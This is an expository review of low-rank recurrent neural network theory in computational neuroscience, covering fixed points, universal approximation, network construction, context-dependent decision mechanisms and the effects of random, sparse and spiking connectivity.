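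A network can also have multiple fixed points because its connectivity is symmetric. Suppose a rank-two network has P populations of equal size, whose means form a regular polygon of radius Rₘ in the plane of the two m loadings and a matching polygon of radius Rₙ in the plane of the two n loadings. Within each population, m and n are uncorrelated, so all feedback comes from the means. Rotating both polygons by one corner leaves the connectivity statistics unchanged, so the flow field has the same symmetry, and one stable fixed point away from zero implies P of them. They exist if the feedback near zero exceeds the leak. That feedback is RₙRₘ times the average of a squared cosine, which is one half, so the condition is RₙRₘ > 2.

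Six populations give six stable points by this method. Five populations give ten, because tanh is symmetric about zero and so every fixed point has a counterpart on the opposite side. When Beiran and colleagues simulated the six-population design with 1,000 neurons, every trajectory ended at one of the six points.

Hopfield's memory network is a special case. Each neuron's entry in each stored pattern is positive or negative, so R patterns divide the neurons into 2ᴿ populations with no variation inside them. For three patterns, the populations sit at the corners of a cube, and the network has six stable states, which correspond to the three patterns and their negatives. If the connections are strong enough, eight more states become stable, each a mixture of all three patterns. These mixtures are the false memories, or spurious states, long known from Hopfield networks. Adding variation within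 the populations does not change the number of fixed points in this example.

### The universal approximation theorem

How far can this go? Beiran and colleagues prove that a rank-R network with enough populations can approximate any R-dimensional flow field to any chosen accuracy. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The approximation covers a finite range of each latent variable.
- The target flow field is bounded in that range and continuous except for separate jumps. At a jump itself, a network with a smooth transfer function can only come close to the target on either side.
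- The transfer function is not a polynomial.
- The network receives a constant input, with different loadings for different populations.

Without input, a network of tanh neurons always has a symmetric flow, meaning that reversing the sign of every latent variable reverses the flow. Such a network cannot, for example, have exactly one stable fixed point away from zero, however many populations it has. A constant input breaks the symmetry by moving each population to a different place on its transfer function.

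The proof rests on a comparison with a feedforward network. Moving the leak in the exact equations to the left side gives, for the vector κ of all latent variables,

dκ/dt + κ = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ φ(mⱼ · κ + Iⱼu).

Here mⱼ and nⱼ contain the R loadings of neuron j in the output and selection vectors, and Iⱼu is its constant input. The right side is the formula of a feedforward network with one hidden layer, in which neuron j is a hidden unit with input weights mⱼ, threshold term Iⱼu and output weights nⱼ/N. Theorems from around 1990 show that such networks can approximate any continuous function on a finite range if the hidden layer is large enough. If the function approximated is dκ/dt + κ for a desired flow, the recurrent network has approximately that flow.

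In the population model, a population replaces each hidden unit, and the means of its m, n and input loadings replace the unit's weights and threshold. Averaging φ over the variation within the population gives a slightly different transfer function, but this function is also not a polynomial, so the theorem still applies. The proof does not require variation within populations, although such variation can make the approximation more efficient.

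In another version of the theorem, the approximation holds for all values of the latent variables. This version requires a bounded transfer function that only rises or only falls, and a target whose flow approaches a pure leak far from zero. The target must meet this second condition because the recurrent input in a network of saturating neurons is bounded, while the leak grows with distance from zero.

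The theorem does not bound the number of populations or provide a procedure for finding their means and covariances. It also does not guarantee that training will find a suitable network, because a task's loss usually constrains only the readout, and many flow fields can produce the same readout. Even a close match to the target flow field may not preserve all of its features. A small error usually shifts stable fixed points and stable cycles only slightly, but it can destroy a ring of fixed points, because the flow must be exactly zero everywhere on the ring.

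### Building a network for a chosen flow field

The effective-circuit equation also suggests a construction method. Once the statistics of m and of the input are fixed, the gains and average rates at any κ are known numbers, and the flow depends linearly on the remaining unknowns, the means of n and its covariances with m. Linear regression can find them. Beiran and colleagues proceed as follows:

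1. Choose the number of populations and the share of neurons in each.
2. Draw the means and variances of the m and input loadings at random for each population.
3. Choose points in the latent space and write down the desired flow at each one.
4. Solve for the means of n and its covariances with m by regression, with a penalty on large values.
5. Draw the loadings of individual neurons from the resulting distributions.

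They tried this on the Van der Pol oscillator, a two-variable system whose oscillation is far from a sine wave. It obeys dx/dt = y and dy/dt = (1 − x²)y − x. Each population of a rank-two network has six unknowns, two means and four covariances, so 15 populations have 90 unknowns. A 30 by 30 grid, with x and y between −3 and 3, gave two equations per point, or 1,800 in total, for finding these unknowns.

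With 15 populations, the network had a limit cycle resembling the target, with some error in its shape and frequency. With 35 populations, the infinite-network equations matched the oscillator much better, but simulated networks did not necessarily improve. Each population had 2,000 neurons in both cases, and the sampling errors grew with the number of populations. Without the penalty in the regression, the unknowns took very large values, and the sampled networks were far from the target. Outside the grid, the flow no longer matched the oscillator, as expected from the theorem, but trajectories that started there still reached the cycle.

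A two-variable oscillator built from fifteen populations of 2,000 neurons uses 30,000 neurons, but much smaller networks can produce one if the modeler sets each neuron's loadings individually. The Neural Engineering Framework takes this approach, and *Efficient Training of Minimal and Maximal Low-Rank Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arora and Pillow, 2025) builds on it. Each neuron's firing rate is treated as a fixed curve or surface over the latent space, called a basis function. Its shape depends on the transfer function φ, the neuron's m loadings and the neuron's input. The basis functions, weighted by the n loadings, add up to the target flow. Arora and Pillow point out that this gives a geometric picture of how choosing tanh or another transfer function affects what a network can represent.

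Arora and Pillow developed methods for both very small and infinitely large networks. To find a very small network for a given flow field, they use matching pursuit, which builds up a sum by repeatedly selecting the basis function that best accounts for the remaining error. A network with infinitely many random neurons amounts to a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and there are well-developed methods for fitting Gaussian processes to data. The fit also yields good settings for the transfer function, and Arora and Pillow report that these settings improve the training of finite networks too. They also speed up training by choosing the activity patterns from which the network can learn most.

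In *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026) extend the construction to systems with random disturbances. Their target has a flow field, called the drift, and a noise strength, called the diffusion. They use the same equivalence with a feedforward network but adjust all the loadings, including those in m, by gradient descent. The loss compares the network's flow field with the target's at points in the latent space, so training doesn't need backpropagation through time. They feed noise into the network only along the output vectors, so it never pushes the activity out of the latent space. In their tests, this training clearly outperformed regression with fixed m loadings.

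Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues reproduced a noisy Van der Pol oscillator with a rank-two network of 64 neurons, which is specified by 322 numbers apart from the noise weights. With the same method, they reproduced the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos in three variables, using 512 neurons, and another chaotic system using 1,024. They also built a memory network that inputs switch between stable states, and another that visits its states in a fixed order on its own. The second network needs asymmetric connections, because with symmetric ones the activity can only move toward lower energy and so cannot cycle. For mathematical convenience, they made the noise equally strong in all latent directions rather than matching it to measurements from neurons. The method cannot produce noise whose strength changes with the state.

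The small networks depend on precise loadings for individual neurons, whereas a sampled network depends little on any single neuron. Beiran and colleagues point out that this makes the sampled network robust to the loss of individual neurons. Its description is also shorter relative to its size, since a few means and covariances summarize thousands of loadings.

### Populations in trained networks

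All these networks were designed, not trained. Valente summarizes experiments that he and other members of Srdjan Ostojic's laboratory in Paris ran to test whether training produces populations and whether the task depends on them. For each of several tasks, they trained ten networks at every rank from one to five and identified the lowest rank that was sufficient. They then fitted one Gaussian, or a mixture of several, to the trained loadings, drew new networks from the fitted distribution, and tested these on the task.

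Resampling discards everything about individual neurons except the means and covariances of their population. If the new networks perform well, those statistics are sufficient for the task. If networks drawn from one Gaussian fail and networks drawn from two succeed, the division into populations matters. The laboratory used four of the tasks already described and a multisensory decision task, in which a network has to combine two signals instead of choosing between them.

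| Task | Lowest sufficient rank | Populations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual decision | 1 | 1 |
| Multisensory decision | 1 | 1 |
| Delayed discrimination | 2 | 1 |
| Context-dependent decision | 1 | 2 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 2 |

Rank and population number vary independently in these results. Delayed discrimination needs two latent variables but only one population, while one latent variable is enough for the context-dependent decision if the network has two populations. According to Valente, several populations are necessary when the mapping from input to output must be flexible, as in the last two tasks, where the correct response to a signal depends on a cue or an earlier sample. Having several populations allows this flexibility because an input can lower the gain of one and leave another responsive, which changes the effective couplings from trial to trial.

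To test whether extra latent variables could replace a second population in the context-dependent task, the laboratory trained networks of higher rank and fitted a single Gaussian to their loadings. They then trained the fitted distribution further to give the one-population networks the best chance, but these networks still fell short of good accuracy. The two-population result for match-to-sample also relied on this additional training, so in that task the fitted Gaussians alone are weaker evidence that two populations capture the trained solution.

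The number of populations can also vary between networks trained on the same task. With different training settings, a network learned the context-dependent decision task with three active populations and a fourth group of neurons that played no part in it. The table therefore shows how many populations are sufficient for each task, and that one is too few for the last two, but a given trained network may have a different number.

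Clusters of loadings can also be accidental. Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows* that different connectivity structures can generate identical dynamics, and that standard ways of training low-rank networks can produce structure that does not affect the dynamics. Resampling partly guards against this, because merging populations that do not matter should leave performance intact. It works best when there are few populations. Beiran and colleagues caution that dividing neurons into discrete populations may no longer make sense if the distribution of loadings requires many Gaussians.

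## How low-rank networks choose between inputs according to context

In the context-dependent decision task, a cue determines which of two noisy signals the network must report. The weights are the same in both contexts, so the cue has to change how the network processes each signal. In a low-rank network, researchers can trace this change from the connectivity vectors through the latent variables to the choices. Networks can solve the task in more than one way, and researchers have not settled which of these solutions brains use.

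### Shifting a threshold at rank two

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic built their solution by combining two of their rank-one threshold detectors. In their version of the task, the stimulus has two features, A and B, and the network should respond only if the average strength of the relevant feature exceeds 0.5. The features enter along random vectors I_A and I_B, and the cues along random vectors C_A and C_B. Apart from random background connections, the connectivity consists of

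m⁽¹⁾ = y_A + ρₘC_A + βₘw and n⁽¹⁾ = I_A + ρₙC_A + βₙw

m⁽²⁾ = y_B + ρₘC_B + βₘw and n⁽²⁾ = I_B + ρₙC_B + βₙw.

Here w contains the readout weights, y_A and y_B are further random vectors, and ρₘ, ρₙ, βₘ and βₙ are fixed numbers. At equilibrium,

κ₁ = G [ρₘρₙκ₁ + βₘβₙ(κ₁ + κ₂) + σ_I²c_A + ρₙγ_A],

where c_A is the strength of feature A, σ_I² is the variance of the loadings in I_A, and γ_A is the strength of the input along C_A. The equation for κ₂ is the same with B in place of A.

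Each term in the bracket comes from a vector that appears in both n⁽¹⁾ and either an output vector or an input. The shared vector C_A gives κ₁ strong feedback onto itself, which makes the network bistable. The readout weights w couple the two latent variables and let a single readout reflect both. I_A lets feature A drive κ₁, and the last term is the effect of the cue. Because the cue's contribution adds to the feature's, it acts like a constant amount of extra evidence, positive or negative.

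A trial starts in the state where both latent variables are negative, which represents no response. If feature A is relevant and strong enough, this state disappears and the activity moves to the state where both variables are positive. In the other context, a negative input along C_A preserves the initial state, so the same stimulus produces no response.

The network also has to average out noise, and the same design makes it slow enough to do so. Without the shared vector w, the overlap matrix would have two equal eigenvalues and the network would have a ring of fixed points. With the values Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used for noisy stimuli, w raises one eigenvalue to 5.34 and leaves the other at 4.14. Only two stable states remain, but movement along the former ring is still slow. Without input, a small disturbance along the ring near either stable state decays with a time constant of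 about 4.5. As the activity moves toward a response, it follows one side of the ring in context A and the other side in context B.

All the loadings in this design come from a single Gaussian population, which is enough because Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic only required a response above a threshold. One population was too few for the context-dependent decision task in the resampling tests because those networks had to report the sign of the relevant signal. An offset that makes positive evidence less effective makes negative evidence more effective, so it cannot remove a signal that may have either sign. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's network has trouble with very noisy stimuli, because large fluctuations of the irrelevant feature can trigger a response.

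### Changing the gain at rank one

To ignore a signal that can be positive or negative, a network has to become less sensitive to it. A rank-one network can do this with two populations. Suppose each contains half of the neurons. In population 1, n covaries with the input vector of signal 1 but not with that of signal 2, and in population 2 the reverse is true. Every neuron may receive both signals, but population 1 passes only signal 1 on to κ, and population 2 passes only signal 2.

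Let q be the covariance of n with the input vector that a population passes on, and σ the covariance of m and n, with the same values in both populations. The effective-circuit equation is then

dκ/dt = −κ + ½σ(G₁ + G₂)κ + ½q(G₁ũ₁ + G₂ũ₂).

All loadings have mean zero, and the cue's loadings do not covary with n, so the cue cannot raise or lower κ by itself and can only change the gains.

In context 1, signal 1 is relevant, and the cue goes to population 2 with a variance of 20. This saturates most of the neurons in population 2. With the erf function of the earlier examples, their average gain drops to

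G₂ = 1/√(1 + 10π) ≈ 0.18.

Population 1 receives no cue, and its gain stays near 1. Relevant evidence therefore counts about 5.7 times as much as irrelevant evidence. Without noise, the network would make a mistake only if the irrelevant evidence pointed the other way and was more than 5.7 times as strong. Raising this ratio to 20 would require a cue with a variance of about 254.

The cue also affects memory, because the suppressed population contributes less to the recurrent feedback. The network can add up evidence without losing it only if the recurrent coupling is 1, so that the feedback cancels the leak. The condition ½σ(1 + 0.18) = 1 gives σ ≈ 1.70. In context 2 the two gains swap and their sum stays the same, so the same weights integrate evidence in both contexts. Without a cue, the coupling would be 1.70, and the network would settle into one of two stable states even without evidence.

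These numbers come from a small-signal approximation, which assumes that the gains depend only on the cue and not on κ or the signals. If m has unit variance, the approximation is good at κ = 0.1, where the stored evidence leaks at 0.7% per time constant, but at κ = 0.5 the leak is 13%. Smaller loadings in m, with larger ones in n to compensate, extend the range over which the network integrates well.

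*The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics* showed that trained low-rank networks also rely on such changes in gain. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic recovered the same mechanism from a full-rank network.

### Does context change the input or its selection?

In 2013, Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues recorded from the frontal cortex of monkeys performing the color and motion task. They found both signals there, including the irrelevant one, and concluded that the recurrent dynamics of this area select the relevant one. Others have proposed that context changes the sensory input before the dynamics act on it.

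Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, made both proposals precise. They assume that the network accumulates evidence along a line of fixed points, called a line attractor. A brief pulse of evidence displaces the firing rates by a vector i, and the activity then relaxes to a new position on the line. In the linear approximation, the shift along the line is the scalar product s · i, where s is the left eigenvector of the linearized dynamics with eigenvalue zero. Neuroscientists call s the selection vector. The term "dynamical selection vector" distinguishes s, a property of the dynamics, from n, which is part of the weights.

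A signal has to produce a larger shift when it is relevant than when it is irrelevant. With Δ for the difference between contexts and a bar for the average over them,

Δ(s · i) = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī.

The term s̄ · Δi is input modulation, in which the cue changes the displacement that a pulse causes. The term Δs · ī is selection-vector modulation, in which the displacement stays the same but the recurrent dynamics carry the network's state to a different position on the line. A network can use any mixture of the two.

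Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, prove that rank-one networks can only use input modulation. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the neurons' gains. Near a fixed point, the firing rates of a rank-one network follow the linear dynamics given by the matrix −1 + Dmnᵀ/N, where 1 stands for the identity matrix. Multiplying from the left by nᵀ gives

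nᵀ(−1 + Dmnᵀ/N) = (−1 + nᵀDm/N) nᵀ.

So n is a left eigenvector, whatever the gains are. On a line attractor the factor in brackets is zero, and the dynamical selection vector points along n in every context. The cue can still change DI, the displacement caused by a pulse along I, as it does in the two-population network. When Zhang and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks of 512 neurons, the dynamical selection vectors kept the same direction across contexts, while the displacements changed.

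But the result depends on the choice of variables. The effect of a pulse on κ is proportional to nᵀDI, and the gains in D can be grouped with either vector. In terms of firing rates, the input is DI and the selection vector is n. In terms of activations, the input is I and the selection vector is Dn, so the same network appears to use selection-vector modulation. The proof for rank-one networks therefore applies to firing rates, which are what experimenters record. Pagan and colleagues point out that Mante and colleagues linearized their trained networks in terms of activations, which made input modulation impossible to detect. The gains that change may belong to the recurrent network itself, so "input modulation" in this sense does not imply that the selection happens in an earlier brain area.

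Pagan and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks without a limit on rank and analyzed their firing rates. Most still relied mainly on selection-vector modulation. The researchers could also engineer networks with any mixture of the mechanisms, and all of these reproduced the main features of the trial-averaged activity in monkeys and rats. The irrelevant signal's presence in frontal cortex had seemed to count against input modulation, but these results show that the two are compatible. The signal can remain visible along directions perpendicular to s, where it has no influence on the choice.

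### Pathways at higher rank

At higher rank, a signal can reach the decision variable through an intermediate latent variable. Zhang and colleagues analyze such networks as graphs, in which the nodes are inputs and latent variables and the arrows are effective couplings. If a signal has a direct route and one through an intermediate variable, its total effect on the decision is

E(input→decision) + E(input→intermediate) × E(intermediate→decision).

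With n_d and n_i for the selection vectors of the decision and intermediate variables, the dynamical selection vector is proportional to

n_d + E(intermediate→decision) n_i.

The weights in n_d and n_i are fixed, but the coupling between the latent variables depends on gains. A cue that changes this coupling turns the dynamical selection vector toward or away from n_i, even if the cue does not affect the neurons that receive the signal. A rank-one network has no intermediate variable, so a cue cannot turn its selection vector in this way.

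To isolate this mechanism, Zhang and colleagues built a network of rank three, with one decision variable and one intermediate variable for each signal. It has 30,000 neurons in three equal populations. The stimulus population receives both signals, passes them to the intermediate variables and maintains the decision. The other two, the cue-1 and cue-2 populations, each receive one cue and carry the intermediate variables to the decision. A cue lowers the average gain of its population from 1 to g, which is about 0.61 for their tanh neurons.

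Signal 1 reaches the decision by two routes, with weight −g through the cue-1 population and +1 through the cue-2 population. In context 1, the cue-1 population has gain g and the cue-2 population has gain 1, so the two routes add up to 1 − g² ≈ 0.63. In context 2, the gains are swapped, and signal 1, which is now irrelevant, cancels out because −g + g = 0. The weights are reversed for signal 2. The cue never affects the stimulus population, so a pulse causes the same initial displacement in both contexts, and selection comes entirely from selection-vector modulation.

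Selection-vector modulation should become more common as the rank rises, because longer pathways have more couplings beyond the input stage that a cue can change. Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction in 3,892 networks trained without a rank limit. They measured dimension as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which gives 1 for a rank-one matrix. The rank correlation between this measure and the share of selection-vector modulation was 0.92. Networks with the lowest sufficient rank therefore solve this task correctly, but differently from most unconstrained networks.

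### Population gating in the auditory cortex

Selection can also happen before the signals reach frontal cortex. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, Joao Barbosa and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed recordings from rats that listened to short sounds with two features, the pitch of a warble and the side from which a noise came. The relevant feature alternated between pitch and location across blocks of trials. The rat was supposed to lick at a port for one value of that feature and not for the other.

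The recordings came from the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to process sound, and from the prelimbic area of the prefrontal cortex. In auditory cortex, a decoder trained to identify a feature on trials where that feature was irrelevant also worked when it was relevant, but a decoder trained on trials where the feature was relevant did much worse when it was irrelevant. This suggests that auditory cortex represents a feature along the same sensory axis in both contexts, and adds activity along another axis if the feature is relevant and calls for a response. The prefrontal neurons represented only the relevant stimulus.

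Barbosa and colleagues then trained a rank-one network on a similar task, with fixed random vectors for the stimuli and the readout. Its activity had the same geometry as the recordings from auditory cortex. Resampling required at least three populations. In context A, population A passes its stimulus to the output, while the cue pushes population B into a low-gain range. In context B, these two populations switch roles. The third population's gain does not depend on context.

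In the network, neurons with low gain are close to saturation and fire at high rates. Each of the two gating populations should therefore fire less before the stimulus in the context where it passes on its stimulus. Barbosa and colleagues used this prediction to look for the populations in recordings, where the weights are unknown, and they report a similar structure in auditory cortex. They also built a model of two brain regions in which prefrontal input controls the gains in auditory cortex, so that fixed connections between the regions carry a different stimulus in each context. The recordings support gating by gain in auditory cortex, but they cannot show that the selection depends on these neurons.

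### Telling the mechanisms apart

The time course of the response to a single pulse can help identify the mechanism. Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a task in which each sound pulse carried evidence about both location and frequency, and recorded 3,495 neurons in the frontal cortex of seven rats. They divide input modulation into a direct part, along the line attractor, and an indirect part, perpendicular to it. Direct modulation makes the response along the line differ between contexts immediately after a pulse, whereas with indirect modulation or selection-vector modulation the difference builds up gradually.

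The time course varied between rats, and even between the two features in the same rat, although all the animals performed well. It also predicted behavior. If the difference builds up slowly, context should barely change the effect of pulses that arrive just before the choice, and the rats' choices followed this pattern (the correlation between the neural and behavioral measures was −0.73). But a gradual difference does not prove that the rank is higher than one, because indirect input modulation can also produce it at rank one.

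Zhang and colleagues propose looking for neurons whose response to a pulse rises and then falls before the choice, as an intermediate latent variable would. In their trained networks, the amount of such activity was closely related to the share of selection-vector modulation. They warn that this measure may be less reliable in brains, where activity unrelated to the task could look similar. They also constructed two networks with different mechanisms but identical activity, so no analysis of recordings alone could tell them apart.

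The direction of the line attractor also constrains the model. In the two-population example, a change in κ affects the firing rates mostly through whichever population has the higher gain, so the line turns by about 72 degrees in the space of firing rates between contexts. In the rats, Pagan and colleagues found that it turned by an average of only 1.6 degrees. The example does not fit these recordings, but another rank-one network still could. If a third population with constant gain carries all the recurrent feedback, and the gating populations have no loadings in m, the line has the same direction in both contexts.

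Silencing one population would be a more direct test, because the networks would make different mistakes. The table shows how strongly each signal drives the decision when signals are small, relative to the relevant signal in the intact network.

| Network | Silenced population | Context 1: signal 1, signal 2 | Context 2: signal 1, signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one, two populations | None | 1, 0.18 | 0.18, 1 |
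| Rank one, two populations | Population 1 | 0, 0.18 | 0, 1 |
| Rank three | None | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Rank three | Cue-1 population | 1.58, −0.96 | 0.96, −0.58 |

In the rank-one network, silencing population 1 removes signal 1, so choices in context 1 depend weakly on signal 2, the wrong signal. In context 2 the network still follows signal 2, but its recurrent coupling falls from 1 to 0.85. Evidence therefore fades with a time constant of about 6.7, and the latest evidence affects the choice most.

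In the rank-three network, silencing the cue-1 population leaves the memory intact but disrupts the cancellation. Both signals then reach the decision in both contexts, and signal 2 pushes it in the wrong direction, so the network would do worse than chance in context 2. This prediction is specific to the weights that Zhang and colleagues chose, and another network with selection-vector modulation could fail differently. The rank-two network of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic has no separate populations, and silencing a random half of its neurons would affect both contexts alike. Their design instead implies that neurons that respond strongly to context are more strongly connected to each other than average.

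Pagan and colleagues silenced the frontal orienting fields, a region involved in decisions about where to turn, on both sides of the brain in three rats. The rats needed the region to perform the task accurately. But silencing a whole region affects all its populations at once, so this experiment cannot distinguish between the mechanisms.

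## Low-rank connectivity combined with random, sparse or spiking connectivity

The reduction to latent variables is exact only when the recurrent connectivity is entirely low-rank. No brain circuit is like this, and most trained networks aren't either, because they keep much of the random matrix they started from. The additional connections push activity out of the span of the output and input vectors, so the equations for the latent variables are no longer complete. These equations can still be a good approximation, depending on how strong the additional connections are and whether they are statistically independent of the low-rank part.

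### Adding a random matrix

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic study networks with the connectivity

J = gχ + P,

where P has low rank. The entries of χ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 1/N, so g sets the strength of the random connections. In the simplest case, P = (1/N) mnᵀ, and χ is independent of m and n. With 1,000 neurons, g = 1 and loadings of unit variance, a typical random weight is about 0.03 and a typical structured weight about 0.001. P can still dominate the collective activity, because its contributions to a neuron's input can all have the same sign, while the random contributions largely cancel.

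What remains of the random contributions is an extra input to each neuron. In a large network, this input has a Gaussian distribution across neurons with variance g²⟨φ²⟩, the average squared firing rate times g². Since it is unrelated to n, it drops out of the weighted sum that drives κ, apart from an error of order 1/√N. It affects κ only indirectly, by moving more neurons onto the flat parts of φ and lowering the average gain. Mean-field theory makes this precise by replacing the random input with noise and requiring the noise to match the activity it produces. For zero-mean Gaussian loadings and an m of unit variance, the static states satisfy

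κ = s G(Δ) κ

Δ = κ² + g²⟨φ²⟩,

where s is the overlap of m and n, and Δ is the variance of the activations. With g = 0, these are the fixed-point equations of the pure rank-one network.

At a non-zero fixed point, the gain must equal 1/s, so the overlap s determines the total variance Δ. Structured and random activity both contribute to this variance. Since Δ does not depend on g, increasing g makes the random contribution larger and κ smaller.

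Changes over time are harder to describe. Near a fixed point, κ and Δ relax together, so an equation for κ alone no longer predicts the response. The theory also describes an average over many draws of χ, and any finite network deviates somewhat from that average.

### The phase diagram

Haim Sompolinsky and colleagues showed in 1988 that activity in large networks with purely random connections decays to zero if g is below 1 and is chaotic if g is above 1. Chaotic activity fluctuates irregularly without settling. Adding P creates a second way for the silent state to become unstable. In a large network, the eigenvalues of J fill a disc of radius g around zero, except for one isolated eigenvalue, called an outlier, at s. The silent state is stable only if both g and s are below 1.

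Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic distinguish four regimes of activity without input.

| Regime | Connectivity | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | s and g both below 1 | Decays to zero |
| Bistable | s above 1, moderate g | Constant, with κ positive or negative |
| Chaotic | g above 1 and much stronger than the structure | Fluctuates around zero, with κ = 0 |
| Chaotic with structure | s above 1, g of comparable strength | Each neuron fluctuates around a mean proportional to its loading in m |

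To show the transitions, they fixed the structure strength s at 2.2 and gradually raised g. Activity along m declined, became chaotic while κ was still different from zero, and finally lost its structure. Their neurons used tanh, but with the erf function of the earlier examples and zero-mean loadings, the transition points can be calculated. The static states are at

κ² = (2/π) [s² − 1 − g² arcsin(1 − 1/s²)].

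Around such a state, the disc of eigenvalues has radius g√⟨φ′²⟩, which is smaller than g because many neurons are saturated. Chaos begins when the radius reaches 1, at g = (2s² − 1)^(1/4).

| g | κ | Share of variance along m | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.56 | 100% | Constant |
| 1 | ±1.36 | 76% | Constant |
| 1.5 | ±1.06 | 46% | Constant |
| 1.72 | ±0.85 | 30% | Onset of chaos |
| 2 | ±0.44 | 8% | Chaotic with structure |
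| Above 2.13 | 0 | 0% | Chaotic |

The structure delays the onset of chaos from g = 1 to g = 1.72. Between 1.72 and 2.13, the network still stores one bit in the sign of κ, although every neuron fluctuates. A readout with weights similar to m can recover the bit by averaging over many neurons, because their independent fluctuations cancel.

An external input breaks the symmetry between the two states, so one can be static while the other is chaotic. In a simulated network of 3,500 neurons, a step input still drove activity mainly in the plane of m and the input vector, as predicted. The random connections added activity outside this plane, and that activity grew quickly with g.

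### Structure that depends on the random connections

Training usually makes the low-rank part depend on χ. In echo-state networks and FORCE learning, for example, the readout weights that serve as n adapt to activity that already depends on χ. In *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure*, Schuessler, Dubreuil and colleagues (2019) worked out the effects of this dependence for networks in which m is independent of χ but n is constructed from both m and χ.

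The selection vector can then overlap with m and also with gχm, the pattern that activity along m produces after passing once through the random connections. Let θₖ be the overlap of n with m after k passes, so that θ₀ = s. If χ is independent of m and n, all the others are zero in a large network. If θ₀ and θ₁ are the only non-zero overlaps, weak activity obeys

da₀/dt = −a₀ + θ₀a₀ + θ₁a₁

da₁/dt = −a₁ + a₀,

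where a₀ is the activity along m and a₁ the activity along gχm. A rank-one structure now has two interacting variables, just as a rank-two network would. The corresponding outliers of J are

λ = θ₀/2 ± √(θ₀²/4 + θ₁).

For θ₀ = 3.5 and θ₁ = −3, the two eigenvalues are 2 and 1.5. For θ₀ = 3 and θ₁ = −2.81, they are about 1.5 ± 0.75i, the same as those of the rank-two oscillator in the earlier table. The random connections thus supply the second direction that oscillation requires.

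Schuessler and colleagues prove that the outliers determine the fixed points and their stability in the same way that the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix do in networks without a random part. At most one pair of fixed points is therefore stable. This holds whether the outliers come from a rank-two structure or from a rank-one structure correlated with the random part χ.

For g below 1, a single number still labels the fixed points of a network with rank-one structure. Replacing the feedback through n with a constant κ gives exactly one fixed point for each value of κ, and these points form a curve. Without the random connectivity χ, the curve is a straight line along m. Adding χ bends it, but three dimensions capture most of it. The fixed points on the curve are strongly correlated with each other, by at least 90% for g up to 0.5. Because of this correlation, a network that learns several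 fixed points one after another can forget the earlier ones.

Creating many outliers this way takes strong connections. Without random connections, a single outlier at 2 requires a P of size 2, measured as the square root of the sum of squared weights. Random connections with g = 0.8 reduce this slightly, to 1.83. But the required size grows exponentially with the number of outliers. Schuessler and colleagues' formula for large numbers of outliers gives a size of about 72 for five outliers spaced evenly from 1.5 to 2.5. By comparison, the random part of a 1,000-neuron network with g = 0.8 has a size of only 25.

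The restriction to one stable pair comes from the assumption that n is Gaussian, which trained readout weights need not satisfy. Schuessler and colleagues point out that Alexander Rivkind and Omri Barak found several stable fixed points in trained networks with the same kind of feedback loop. Such networks can therefore have more stable fixed points than Schuessler and colleagues' theory allows.

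### Sparse connectivity

A cortical neuron receives connections from only a small fraction of the neurons around it. Randomly deleting entries from a low-rank matrix generally gives it full rank, so the strict definition of a low-rank network would exclude most networks made sparse this way. *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Herbert and Ostojic, 2022) examined how much this matters by setting a random fraction f of the connections in rank-one networks to zero.

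One can write the remaining matrix as (1 − f)P plus a remainder with mean zero. The first part still has rank one, and its eigenvalue is (1 − f)s. The remainder acts much like a random matrix. If the loadings in m and n have variance σ², it produces a disc of eigenvalues with radius

R = σ² √(f(1 − f)/N).

Deletion therefore weakens the structure and adds randomness. If a network of 1,000 neurons with σ² = 16 and s = 4 loses half its connections, the outlier is at 2 and the disc has a radius of only 0.25, so the network remains bistable. The memory disappears once more than 75% of the connections are gone, because the outlier falls below 1. The disc is still small at that point, so the memory fails because feedback is too weak, not because of randomness.

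Dividing the remaining connections by 1 − f strengthens them and restores the outlier to s. It also changes the radius to σ²√(f/C), where C is the average number of connections each neuron keeps. So a large network can be very sparse as long as each neuron keeps enough connections. With 90% of connections deleted and σ² = 16, the radius is 1.52 for C = 100 and 0.48 for C = 1,000.

Herbert and Ostojic found that their formulas accurately predicted the eigenvalues of finite matrices. Their examples include networks with 50%, about 80% and 90% of the connections removed. In the sparsest network, each of 2,000 neurons kept 200 connections, and the weights were large enough to place the outlier eigenvalue at 1.6 and the edge of the disc at 1.2. They conclude that low-dimensional dynamics persist at biologically realistic levels of sparsity.

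The remainder is not exactly equivalent to a random matrix, because it is proportional to the original weights, so neurons with large loadings in m receive more of the random input. In a network that already contains a random matrix, deleting 90% of all connections reduces the outlier eigenvalue to 10% of its original value but the radius of the random part only to 32%, which shifts the balance toward chaos.

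### Spiking networks

In *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure*, Cimeša, Ciric and Ostojic (2023) tested whether the rate theory also applies to integrate-and-fire neurons, which accumulate input and emit an electrical impulse, or spike, when they reach a threshold. They added a weak rank-one matrix to a sparse network of 12,500 excitatory and inhibitory neurons that fired irregularly and asynchronously. They estimated each neuron's rate by averaging its spikes over about 100 milliseconds. An input perpendicular to n changed the rates only along the input vector, while an input that overlapped with n also produced activity along m, as the rate theory predicts. If the input vector and m had mean zero, the pattern of activity changed but the average firing rate did not.

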